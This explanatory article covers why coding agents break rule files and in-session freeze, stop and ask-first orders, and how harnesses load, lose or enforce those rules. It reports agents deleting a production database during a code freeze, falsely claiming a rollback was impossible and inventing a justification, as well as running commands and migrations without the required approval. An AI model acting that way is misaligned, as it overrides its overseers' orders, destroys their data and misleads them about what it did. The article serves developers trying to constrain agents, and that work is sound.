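# Why coding agents break project rules and do-not-touch orders

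## Rule files, in-session orders and how each can fail

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop, with some independence. Developers give these agents rules in files that apply to every task and in messages typed during the work, and the agents sometimes break them. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when an order to change nothing was in force. Most breaches do far less damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on safer file systems for agents, lists a more ordinary complaint in which a developer had written a "never commit" rule, but the agent committed code (recorded it in the project's version history) without permission and then, by the developer's account, made up a justification.

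### From text to commands

The model inside a coding agent can only take in and produce text. It needs a separate program, the harness, to build its input and carry out its commands, such as deleting a file. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are all harnesses.

Suppose a developer types "the invoice tests fail, please fix them". The harness combines the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the project's rule files and the developer's message into one long text. The maker of the harness wrote the system prompt, which comes first and usually has the most authority. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance to run the test command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model now has the error messages in its input and may output a request to open a file. This repeats, sometimes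 for hundreds of rounds, until the model replies without requesting a tool.

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" to mean the complete input to a single model call. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at one time. An order can influence the agent's next command only if the context contains its words or some trace of them. Anthropic's documentation notes that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, so an order typed in one session has no effect in the next unless a person or program adds it again.

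The harness is the other place to stop a command, because every request passes through it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code only reads by default and needs the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. But approving every step is tedious, and developers who want an agent to work alone for an hour have to loosen these checks. The agent is then restrained mostly by written instructions, and Anthropic says Claude treats rule files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, the company recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs before it carries out a request.

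### Standing rules and orders of the moment

A developer can forbid something in a rule file or in an order given during the session. A rule file is a text file of standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Its name depends on the harness: CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, copilot-instructions.md for GitHub Copilot, .cursorrules in older Cursor projects, and AGENTS.md for Codex and increasingly for the others. Research papers often call it an "agent context file". *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses load these files automatically at the start of a session, so developers don't have to restate their expectations every time. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives "never commit credentials" and "do not edit generated files" as typical lines.

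The other way is an in-session order, an instruction that the user types during the work, such as a freeze, a stop or "ask me before you delete anything". It covers circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the rule file, and at first it exists only in the conversation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case from real use. A user told an agent to stand down on installing a certain tool, and the agent acknowledged the order. The agent also had a general instruction to be resourceful before asking. Later the user forwarded content that made this general instruction more salient, and wrote an ambiguous "continué". Nothing in the software enforced the earlier order, and the agent took the word as authorization and went ahead.

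### What rule files contain and how common they are

Most of the text in rule files is practical information about a project. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 rule files from 1,925 GitHub repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) and classified the contents of a sample of 332 by hand. Of these, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% gave implementation details such as coding style, and 63.0% explained how to build and run the software. Security came up in 14.8%, a category that includes descriptions of a project's security design as well as prohibitions.

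Developers often forbid things in rule files. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, split the rule files of about 6,000 popular projects into single statements and used language models to classify them. The files prohibited something in 77.8% of the projects. Prohibitions made up only 15.8% of a project's directives on average, and some covered minor matters such as crediting an AI tool in a commit message. Neither survey reports how many files forbid destructive commands, which would be the most useful figure. The classification by topic is also rough, since the models matched Zarzycki's own choice of subject area at most half the time on a sample of 60 statements.

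These surveys also found that developers usually give no reason for their rules and that the files are long and growing, both of which bear on obedience. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives came without a reason, and only about one project in ten had any incident or other evidence cited in its files. An agent told only "never" has little to help it judge whether an unusual case falls under the rule. The median project in the census had 818 words of instructions, and a tenth had more than 3,000. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the typical edit deleted fewer than 15 for all three harnesses they studied.

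Agents write some of the text in rule files. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found that 23.8% of rule files entered their repositories in a commit that credits an AI tool. Some developers may therefore never have read every rule in their own file.

How common the files are depends on where one looks. One figure in circulation is 90.6%, from Galster and colleagues, who found rule files in 2,586 of 2,853 repositories. Those 2,853, however, were repositories that already had some configuration for an AI coding tool. The team had screened 32,564 established software projects to find them, so the share among all projects in February 2026 was about 8%. (Tsuchida and colleagues quote the 90.6% without this condition, which makes the practice look nearly universal.)

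The share has grown quickly since. In October 2026 Zarzycki found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in the top folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories and 59.6% of the 89 most popular. In November Baltes and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the February team, counted rule files in 10,026 of 40,901 projects, or 24.5%, which appears to be about triple the February share. The exact factor is uncertain because the two samples used different filters and the later one covered an additional tool, but the share very likely rose. All these counts leave out private company code, and a file in a repository does not prove that anyone runs an agent there.

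### Four ways an order can fail

A hypothetical company keeps its customers' orders in a production database, the live database its business runs on. Its rule file contains this line: "Never run migrations on the production database. Ask first." A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column or removing a table, and a bad one can destroy data. The company's coding agent runs a migration on the production database without asking, and a table disappears. The developer can see that the agent broke the rule, but any of four different events may have led to the breach.

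A rule may never reach the model. For example, a developer might put it in a CLAUDE.md file inside the database folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a subfolder's file only once the agent reads or changes another file there, so an agent that starts a migration from the top folder without opening anything below it starts without the rule. An in-session order can also be lost when the main agent gives part of the job to a subagent, which has its own context window, and doesn't pass the order on.

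A rule can also reach the model and later drop out of its context. Suppose a developer types an order into the conversation in the morning. By afternoon the context window is full, and the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The summary records the bug, the files involved and the next step, but omits the order. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a user's complaint that Claude Code silently drops both rule-file rules and session constraints as the context window fills. This is the user's diagnosis, and it is difficult to tell from the outside whether a rule is gone or is still in the context but no longer has any effect.

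An agent overlooks a rule when the rule is still in its context but has no effect on what it does. For example, the rule might be on line 140 of a 300-line file, and the agent's written reasoning goes from a failing test to a missing column to the migration command without mentioning the rule. *ContextCov* (2026), which proposes turning rule files into automatic checks, calls this instruction omission. It distinguishes this from instruction override, where the agent puts finishing the task, or the conventions of the surrounding code, ahead of the project's written guidance.

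An override in the example would leave a different record. The agent would note that the rule forbids production migrations, reason that the user wants the release out today and that the migration is small, and run it. A misreading can have much the same outward result, but the agent believes it is complying. It may take "go ahead with the release" as the permission the rule requires, or use a command that resets the database without counting that as a migration. The rule's wording can contribute to the misreading, since "never" and "ask first" do not quite agree.

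Agents can break a rule even when the model has received it. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of persistent agents in realistic work environments, the rule had appeared in the agent's input in 99.1% of 1,016 violations of a documented rule, almost always before the agent began the main work. This percentage does not carry over to rule files, because the agents in that test found the rule in a document they opened, which guarantees more attention than a file loaded silently at the start.

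The four failures need different repairs. If the rule file never loaded, emphasizing the rule changes nothing. The developer has to find out which files the harness read, and Claude Code has a command that lists them. If an order was lost from the input, the developer has to put it back, preferably through a file that the harness rereads. If the agent overlooked a rule, a shorter file may help; Anthropic says longer files reduce adherence and advises keeping them under 200 lines. Clearer wording can prevent some misreadings. If the agent cites the rule and breaks it anyway, more text is a weak remedy, and the company in the example would do better to block the migration command in the harness or keep the production password away from the agent.

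Such a block also works in all four cases, because it does not depend on what the model has read. But few rules have one. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match is required. Many rules are too loosely worded for a program to check. Controls can also have gaps. In another complaint from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent read files in a forbidden folder by using a tool that the block did not cover.

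The right fix depends on which failure occurred, but the evidence on this is thinner than the number of studies suggests. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of harness and model on 358 programming tasks with explicit constraints. It most often labelled the broken constraints as missed or deprioritized, which roughly means overlooked or overridden. The paper offers these labels as hypotheses about behaviour and does not claim to have isolated causes.

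Causes are even harder to identify in real sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Across all episodes, the team attributed 4.30% to lost context and 2.44% to the agent's defaults overriding a constraint. Another 36.49% went into a residual category for instructions that the agent had clearly received but failed to follow, which includes both overlooked instructions and most cases of overriding. The team could not determine a cause from the log in 26.85% of episodes. A language model assigned the labels, and its cause labels matched those of human experts 72% of the time. The logs also record only the conversation, not the full input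 that the harness assembled, so a rule file that never loaded can look exactly like one that the agent disregarded.

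## How a rule file reaches the model

A rule file has no effect until the harness copies its text into the model's input. Each harness looks for particular file names in particular folders and usually skips anything else without an error message. Switching models within a harness doesn't change which files it looks for. According to Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code*, a developer who picks a Claude model inside a Copilot session is still using the Copilot harness, which reads the files on Copilot's list.

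### File names and folders

The lists below come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* for Codex, Cursor's *Rules*, and GitHub's guide to Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal.

| Harness | Project files it reads | When rules for one part of the project load |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md; files in .claude/rules | When the agent reads or changes a file in that folder, or one that matches a pattern |
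| Codex | AGENTS.override.md or AGENTS.md | At launch, and only for folders between the project's top folder and the working folder |
| Cursor | .mdc files in .cursor/rules; AGENTS.md; CLAUDE.md | When a matching file is in context, when the agent judges the rule relevant, or when the user names it |
| Copilot CLI | .github/copilot-instructions.md; AGENTS.md; CLAUDE.md; GEMINI.md; files in .github/instructions | When the agent works on a file in that folder, or one that matches a pattern |

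All four also read personal instructions from the developer's home folder, which apply to every project. Cursor's *Rules* help page calls the older .cursorrules file legacy and advises moving its text into the newer format.

Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the developer launched it and in every folder above, then joins them into one text with the outermost first. Codex searches from the top of the project down to the working folder and takes at most one file per folder. If a folder holds both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex reads only the override. The override is useful for a temporary change, but if a colleague forgets to delete it, the rules in the AGENTS.md beside it don't reach the model.

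Claude Code used to ignore AGENTS.md, so Anthropic told users to create a CLAUDE.md containing the line "@AGENTS.md", which imports the other file. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md without that line, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md (a file meant for private notes) in the working folder or above it. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore loses the team's rules on their own machine, unless they change a setting so that Claude Code reads both. The import line still works and never makes Claude Code load AGENTS.md twice.

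Different Copilot products read different rule files. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md for the cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, but none of them for Copilot's code review. For Copilot CLI, the same page lists only AGENTS.md, but GitHub's guide to the tool lists all three. A team that keeps its rules in CLAUDE.md should test whether the Copilot product it uses reads that file before relying on it.

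### Rules that load on a trigger

Loading every rule in every session fills the context window with text that mostly doesn't apply, so harnesses let developers attach rules to parts of a project. In Claude Code, a file in .claude/rules can begin with a list of path patterns, and its text loads once the agent opens or edits a matching file. Copilot and Cursor support similar path patterns.

Loading a rule only when the agent opens certain files works well for rules about how to write code, but less well for bans on commands. An agent can run a command, such as the production migration in the earlier example, without opening the files that would trigger the rule, so such a ban belongs in a file that always loads.

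Codex relies more on the model to find rule files. At launch, it doesn't search below the working folder, so a session that starts at the top of the project begins without database/AGENTS.md. In a change titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, OpenAI added a built-in instruction for the model to check for such files when it works in a subfolder. Whether the model sees the rule then depends on whether it checks.

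Cursor also has a type of rule that the agent fetches when the rule's one-line description seems relevant. If a rule has no description or file pattern and isn't set to apply always, it loads only when the user mentions it by name. Cursor's sample of this last type is a set of database migration rules, including one never to alter a column type in place. If someone copies the sample's header for a real prohibition, the model won't see that prohibition unless the user mentions the rule by name.

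Imports can fail because of small details. In Claude Code, "@" followed by a path imports another file, and imported files can import others up to four steps deep. But a path in quotation marks or backticks imports nothing, and an unescaped space cuts the path short. If an import points outside the working folder, Claude Code asks for approval only once per project, and if the user refuses, the import stays off. Copilot CLI accepts the same notation in some rule files but not in GEMINI.md or pattern-based ones.

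A sentence such as "see docs/database.md for the migration rules" doesn't import the file, and Microsoft warns that even a proper link doesn't guarantee that the linked text reaches the model. The agent has to decide to open the file, and agents often don't. In one experiment, they opened a project's contribution policy in only 3.5% of runs.

Size limits can also remove rules. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 words. It starts at the top of the project, so it drops the files closest to the work, which tend to hold the most specific rules. When Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file at launch, it includes the whole file up to 4 MiB, far more than anyone would write by hand. For files that load on a trigger, the limit is 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token context window (a token is a word or part of one). If a file exceeds that limit, the model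 gets the start of the file and a note telling it to read the rest.

### Where the text goes in the input

Model providers label each piece of the input with a role. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists OpenAI's roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). Codex sends its built-in instructions first, then a developer-role message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. It then sends a user-role message containing what Bolin calls "user instructions", collected from several sources, followed by a short description of the working folder and, last, the request the developer typed. InfoQ's summary of Bolin's post (2026) lists AGENTS.md as part of this input, not of the system message.

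Anthropic confirms that Claude Code similarly puts the text of CLAUDE.md in a user message after the system prompt. Cursor describes its rules as "system-level instructions" and puts them at the start of the context, but this doesn't establish which message role they have.

Claude Code has also sent the file with a disclaimer. Kyle (2025), in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a post on the blog of the software company HumanLayer, recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. The message containing CLAUDE.md included a reminder that "this context may or may not be relevant to your tasks" and an instruction not to respond to it unless it was highly relevant. Anthropic's documentation confirms that CLAUDE.md is sent as a user message but doesn't mention this wording, so current versions may differ. Kyle concludes that Claude ignores rules it considers irrelevant. That is a reasonable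 reading, but Kyle didn't compare Claude's behaviour with and without the reminder. The wording is also a better explanation for neglected style rules than for destroyed databases, because a ban on production migrations would seem highly relevant to an agent about to run one.

Developers can move a rule to a higher level. Codex has a developer_instructions setting, which sends its text with the developer role. Claude Code has a launch option that appends text to the system prompt, but the user has to pass it at every launch. It also has output styles, which are files whose text goes into the system prompt. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says output styles carry the most weight of the written methods. But by default, a custom style replaces built-in instructions about security and running tests, so a developer who adds one rule this way could lose several others.

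### Which instruction should win

The roles matter because companies train models to treat them differently. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They wanted to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. They ranked system messages above user messages, with tool outputs at the bottom. They then trained GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted with higher-ranked ones and to disregard those that conflicted. The trained model resisted many more attacks, including kinds it had not seen in training.

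Tests have found that models often failed to follow the ranking. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 cases in which instructions from different levels agreed or conflicted. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model handled only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simple conflicts over matters such as format, and found that putting an instruction in the system message didn't reliably give it priority. Models also favoured certain kinds of instruction wherever they appeared. Vendors have since replaced the models in both tests, and neither test measured coding agents at work, so the figures are a poor guide to current failure rates.

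In Codex and Claude Code, the rule file and the developer's latest message both have the user role, so ranking messages by role can't settle a disagreement between them. OpenAI settles it in Codex's built-in instructions, where *prompt to read AGENTS.md files* gives direct instructions from the system, developer or user precedence over AGENTS.md. If the developer types "run the migration on production now", Codex should run it even if the file forbids it, which is sensible because the developer has just given the permission that the rule requires.

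"Get the release out today" is harder to interpret because it doesn't mention the rule or clearly grant an exception, and an order of precedence can't settle whether it counts as one. The model may also favour the newer message because of its position. Anthropic acknowledges in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start, where rule files sit.

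The vendors also differ on what happens when two rule files conflict. OpenAI expects files closer to the working folder to take precedence because they come later in the text. Cursor ranks team rules above project rules and project rules above personal ones. GitHub gives precedence to the nearest AGENTS.md in its general Copilot instructions but defines no general order for Copilot CLI. Anthropic once gave project rules priority over personal rules, but now warns that Claude may follow either. All four harnesses merge the files into one input, so these orders are mostly expectations about how the model will handle a contradiction. Removing the contradiction is safer than relying on the order.

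A rule file can also conflict with the harness's own instructions. Claude Code has built-in guidance on commits and pull requests (proposals to merge a change), and Anthropic advises developers to turn it off if their CLAUDE.md covers the same topics.

### What vendors promise

No vendor here presents rule files as a way to guarantee behaviour. Anthropic calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen. It expects Claude to follow such a rule most of the time, but warns that the model can fail under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after a prompt injection. Microsoft says instructions "don't guarantee compliance" and don't replace tests, code review or security controls. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends AGENTS.md for "durable guidance".

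In Cursor, team administrators can tick a box labelled "Enforce this rule", which stops team members from turning the rule off. The rule's text then reaches the model in everyone's sessions, but the model can still break the rule. Cursor warns that "AI guidance should not be your only security control".

### Loading failures and subagents

In the simplest failures, a rule file doesn't reach the model because it has the wrong name or is in the wrong folder. Cursor ignores a plain .md file in .cursor/rules because project rules there must end in .mdc. Claude Code can work in folders outside the project, but by default it doesn't load their CLAUDE.md files, so an agent may edit a shared library without that library's rules. Private rules can also go missing when a developer runs agents in several working copies of a repository. Anthropic recommends having Git ignore CLAUDE.local.md, which holds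 these rules, but then the file exists only in the copy where the developer created it.

Codex builds its set of instructions once per run, and Copilot CLI doesn't apply edits to a rule file during an active session. If a developer adds a rule after a mistake and tells the agent to carry on, the agent may keep using the old version of the file until the next restart.

Rules can also fail to reach subagents. In Claude Code, two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the project's main CLAUDE.md files to save time and money. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that most rules needn't reach them, because the main agent still has the full file when it reads their results. Both are limited to read-only tools, so the more likely harm is a plan that overlooks a rule. Other subagents receive the files unless the developer has set an option to omit them.

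Orders given during a session are more easily lost than rules in the file. Except for a fork, which inherits the whole conversation, a subagent sees none of the earlier messages. It works from a task description that the main agent writes. Suppose the developer typed "don't touch the customers table today" in the morning, and the main agent later delegates with the words "clean up the test data and rerun the suite". The subagent has the rule file but not the order. By default, subagents can create further subagents up to three layers deep, and the order has to be passed on each time. Anthropic advises restating a vital rule when asking for the delegation. A deny rule in the settings makes the harness block a command in both the main conversation and its subagents.

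Developers can usually check which rule files an agent has loaded. In Claude Code, the /context command lists the files that loaded at launch, and a line appears in the terminal when a subfolder's file loads later. In Copilot CLI, /instructions lists the instruction files, and Cursor shows rules and their status under Customize. For Codex, OpenAI suggests asking the agent to summarize its current instructions or looking in the session log. The log is better evidence because the model's summary may be inaccurate.

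A listing doesn't always prove that the text reached the model. In VS Code, the customizations editor shows whether the harness discovered the file, and the references under a reply or the debug log show whether the harness included it in the request. To check whether the agent follows the file, Microsoft recommends starting a new chat and giving the agent a small task to which the rule applies, without repeating the rule. Claude Code can run a script whenever an instruction file loads to record which file loaded, when and why. After a breach, the developer can compare the load time with the time of the forbidden command.

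## Freeze, stop and ask-first orders given during a session

When the user types an order during a session, the harness adds it to the conversation without having to find it first. The main agent receives it with the next model call, though subagents may not. Agents still break such orders. In the best-known case, the user had repeated the order and also had a similar rule in a file.

### The Replit code freeze

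Replit builds and hosts apps from descriptions in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025. Over nine days and more than 100 hours, he had its agent build a web app around a database of business contacts, and he posted about it on X as he went. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

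By the eighth day, Lemkin was trying to contain what he called "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", in posts quoted by Tom's Hardware in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He told the agent to freeze the code. The project's rule file, replit.md, apparently contained a similar order. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that the file forbade changes without explicit permission and required it to show every proposed change first.

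The number of times Lemkin repeated the freeze order is less certain than most retellings suggest. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters among the freeze orders. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) takes the same number from a video in which Lemkin was describing other errors, including a 4,000-record database of invented people, so the eleven warnings may have been about those errors.

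On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the contact records were gone. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a "code and action freeze", and it replied that it had. It said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement that Fortune quoted that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The record counts come from the agent's messages, and SaaStr later repeated them. The agent's word is the only evidence that it panicked, and its confession was wrong on at least one checkable point, because it claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on a project nine days old.

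If the database looked empty before the agent ran the command, either a query had failed or something had already removed the data. The agent may have run the command as a repair, because a script named db:push usually changes a database's structure to match a description in the code, though it can drop tables or columns in the process. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check this.

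The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That could explain the error without any intent to deceive, although Lemkin called it lying. According to heise online, he also said that although the data was real, the app was only a demo.

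Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), promised to reimburse Lemkin and conduct a postmortem. Replit had used a single database for preview, testing and live use, so a command that the agent ran during development could destroy live data. Replit's main fix was to give each app separate development and production databases, a setup that its *Production Databases* still describes. SaaStr reports that Replit also restricted the agent to the development database by default. Under this setup, the same command would not have deleted the live records, even if the agent had ignored the freeze.

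The freeze itself was harder to fix. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. He added that seconds after that post, the agent broke the freeze again in their first exchange of the day. Masad promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code, and Replit later announced it in a post titled *Introducing Plan Mode*. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. One likely reason is that users have to leave planning mode to get any work done, and after that only the instruction itself restrains the agent.

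The public record doesn't establish which failure caused the deletion. The agent could cite the rule afterwards, but this doesn't prove the rule was in its context when it ran the command. The agent may have lost the rule during a long project, overlooked it, overridden it, or assumed a repair was exempt.

### Orders to ask first

An ask-first order requires more of the agent than a ban does, because the agent has to recognize when to ask and then wait for an answer. In March 2026, the security blog SkillShield (2026) described a complaint a developer had filed as issue 40537 in Claude Code's public tracker. The developer used Claude Code on home equipment and had a CLAUDE.md rule that required the agent to analyse a problem, propose a solution and wait for a decision. When the developer asked it to analyse a timezone setting, the agent sent a command that changed the setting on a physical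 smart meter.

The new value was harmless, and the developer's account is the only evidence. But both the standing rule and the message typed that day called for analysis only, and the agent apparently took a question about a fault as a request to repair it. By contrast, in the stand-down case from *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, the user's ambiguous "continué" gave the agent at least some reason to think it had permission.

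Anthropic's internal incident log includes similar behaviour by its staff's agents. One agent deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another attempted migrations on a production database. The company attributes both incidents to an "overeager" model that took initiative the user hadn't intended. An agent with this tendency is likely to act without asking when the next step seems obvious.

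The harness can also undermine an ask-first order. NoCode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece, reports that a Claude Code version released on 1 July 2026 let the agent answer its own questions and act on the answers if the user didn't reply within 60 seconds. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, the harness encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that Claude still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it doing so.

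Developers can instead have the harness prompt the user for approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends adding an "ask" rule to the settings. If the rule names git push, for instance, Claude Code prompts the user before running any matching command, and the classifier can't approve it on the user's behalf. The rule applies even if the model loses track of the order, but it matches the text of the command, so the developer has to know in advance which commands to list.

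### How an order differs from a rule file

An in-session order and a rule file have the same role in Claude Code and Codex, but they differ in other ways that affect whether the agent obeys.

| | In-session order | Rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the input | In the conversation, where the user typed it | Near the start, or later if it loads on a trigger |
| Recency | Newest at first, then older with every message and command output | Usually older than the whole conversation |
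| Duration | The current session | Every session in which the harness loads the file |
| What ends it | A later message, a new session, or a summary that omits it | Someone edits, moves or deletes the file |
| Copy on disk | At most in the session's log, which a new session doesn't load | Yes, and the harness can load it again |

An order loses the advantage of being recent as the session continues. When a developer types "don't touch the customers table", the order is the last thing in the input. An hour later, the outputs of a hundred commands may come after it, along with newer requests that now have that advantage.

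The copy of the order on disk matters when the conversation ends or is shortened. Claude Code saves each session's transcript, so a user who resumes a session gets the conversation back, but typing /clear starts a new session without the order. Compaction, which shortens the conversation, can also remove an order during a session. This apparently happened to a user whose agent deleted emails after being told not to act until the user said so.

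Anthropic says Claude Code's classifier treats a statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, including ones it would normally allow. But Claude Code doesn't store the statement as a rule. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check, so if compaction removes the message, both the model and the classifier lose the order.

Copying the order into CLAUDE.md makes it last longer, and because the classifier also reads that file, the order continues to influence both the agent and the classifier. But someone has to remember to remove it. A freeze left in the file after the release would forbid changes in every later session. Agents would then often have good reason to disregard the rule, so their behavior would be a poor test of whether it works.

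### Why "freeze" is hard to apply

When a software team announces a freeze, people usually know which release it protects and whom to ask for an exception. A developer who types "code freeze" to an agent may not tell it either of these things. The message also has no end date, so if the developer comes back the next morning with a new task, the agent has to guess whether the freeze still holds.

The scope of a freeze is equally unclear. "Code freeze" literally covers code, but a developer worried about a live system also wants the database left alone. Lemkin's "code and action freeze" was broader, but read literally, it would stop the agent from running even a harmless query to answer a question. Tests are hard to classify because they normally count as safe checks, yet Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

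The hardest case is a later request that seems to conflict with the freeze. Suppose the developer in the earlier example types "code freeze until the release", then an hour later writes "the invoice page is blank, can you fix it?" The developer may want an exception for this one fault, may have forgotten the freeze, or may expect a proposed fix to apply after the release. Because the request is newer and more specific than the freeze, an agent can edit the code believing the user has just lifted the freeze, and the user will see a plain breach. The agent could find out with one short question, but an overeager agent is likely to treat the request as permission.

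Anthropic has written rules for this problem into auto mode. A boundary the user states stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, and Claude's judgment that some condition has been met doesn't lift it. Approval of a blocked action also has to be specific. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user has to name that action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch, and the approval normally covers only one action.

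Developers can use these rules in their own orders. For example, a developer could write, "Until I write 'freeze lifted', don't edit files or run anything that writes to a database; if I ask for a fix, only describe it." This order specifies when the freeze ends, what it forbids and how the agent should handle later requests. The agent can still disobey the order, but is less likely to misread it.

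Auto mode would do little to enforce an ordinary code freeze, however. Claude Code approves most file edits in the working folder before they reach the classifier, because checking each one would be slow. So the classifier can block a push or deployment that the user has forbidden, but an order not to change any code depends almost entirely on the main model. The classifier is also a model, so it can misread an order, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

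### What happens when a user says stop

A user who sees an agent doing something wrong may type "stop" and press Enter. In Claude Code, this doesn't interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that the harness queues the message and, if tool calls are running, passes it to the model when they finish. If the agent has started a script that deletes old tables, the script runs to its end before the model reads "stop", and even then the agent stops only if the model complies.

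Other harnesses deliver the message at different times. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes a steer mode in which a message reaches the agent at the next safe point, without interrupting an action in progress. In Kimi CLI, pressing Enter holds the message until the agent finishes its turn, which could be many commands later, while pressing Ctrl+S delivers it during the turn. A developer used to Claude Code who types "stop" and presses Enter in Kimi CLI may find that the agent completes the job first.

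Claude Code's Ctrl+Enter shortcut sends queued messages immediately, but it may not stop the work. If the agent is running shell commands or subagents, Claude Code moves them to the background, where they continue while the model processes the message, so the shortcut won't stop a command that is deleting data.

Pressing Esc in Claude Code, or Ctrl-C in Kimi CLI, interrupts the agent. The harness stops the current turn, so the interrupt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but someone has to be watching to use it. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had ordered the freeze and then returned to the project to find the records erased, when it was too late to interrupt the agent.

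An interrupt can't undo a completed command, and a remote server may continue work it has already accepted. Background commands have to be stopped separately, which the user can do with /tasks. When a command exceeds its time limit, Claude Code usually moves it to the background automatically, so the user may not realize it is still running.

When the user presses Esc, Claude Code keeps any queued messages and sends them right away. If the user had earlier queued "then delete the old branches", the model receives that request as soon as the user interrupts it. Pressing Up before Esc takes queued messages back. The interrupt also lasts only until the user's next message, which restarts the loop. The model may then resume the interrupted work unless that message rules it out.

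A planning or read-only mode restrains the agent for longer. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and write a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. This block doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but the agent can still run shell commands to explore the project. Depending on the settings, either the classifier reviews these commands or the user has to approve any that aren't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

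Plan mode loses most of this force in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The harness is no longer guaranteed to block edits, and with a few exceptions, the model can run commands while planning without a classifier check or a permission prompt. The restriction then depends mainly on the model complying. Such sessions are common, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

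Plan mode can also end by accident. Shift+Tab normally takes the user out of plan mode, but when Claude Code is asking for approval of a plan, the same key approves it and the agent starts editing.

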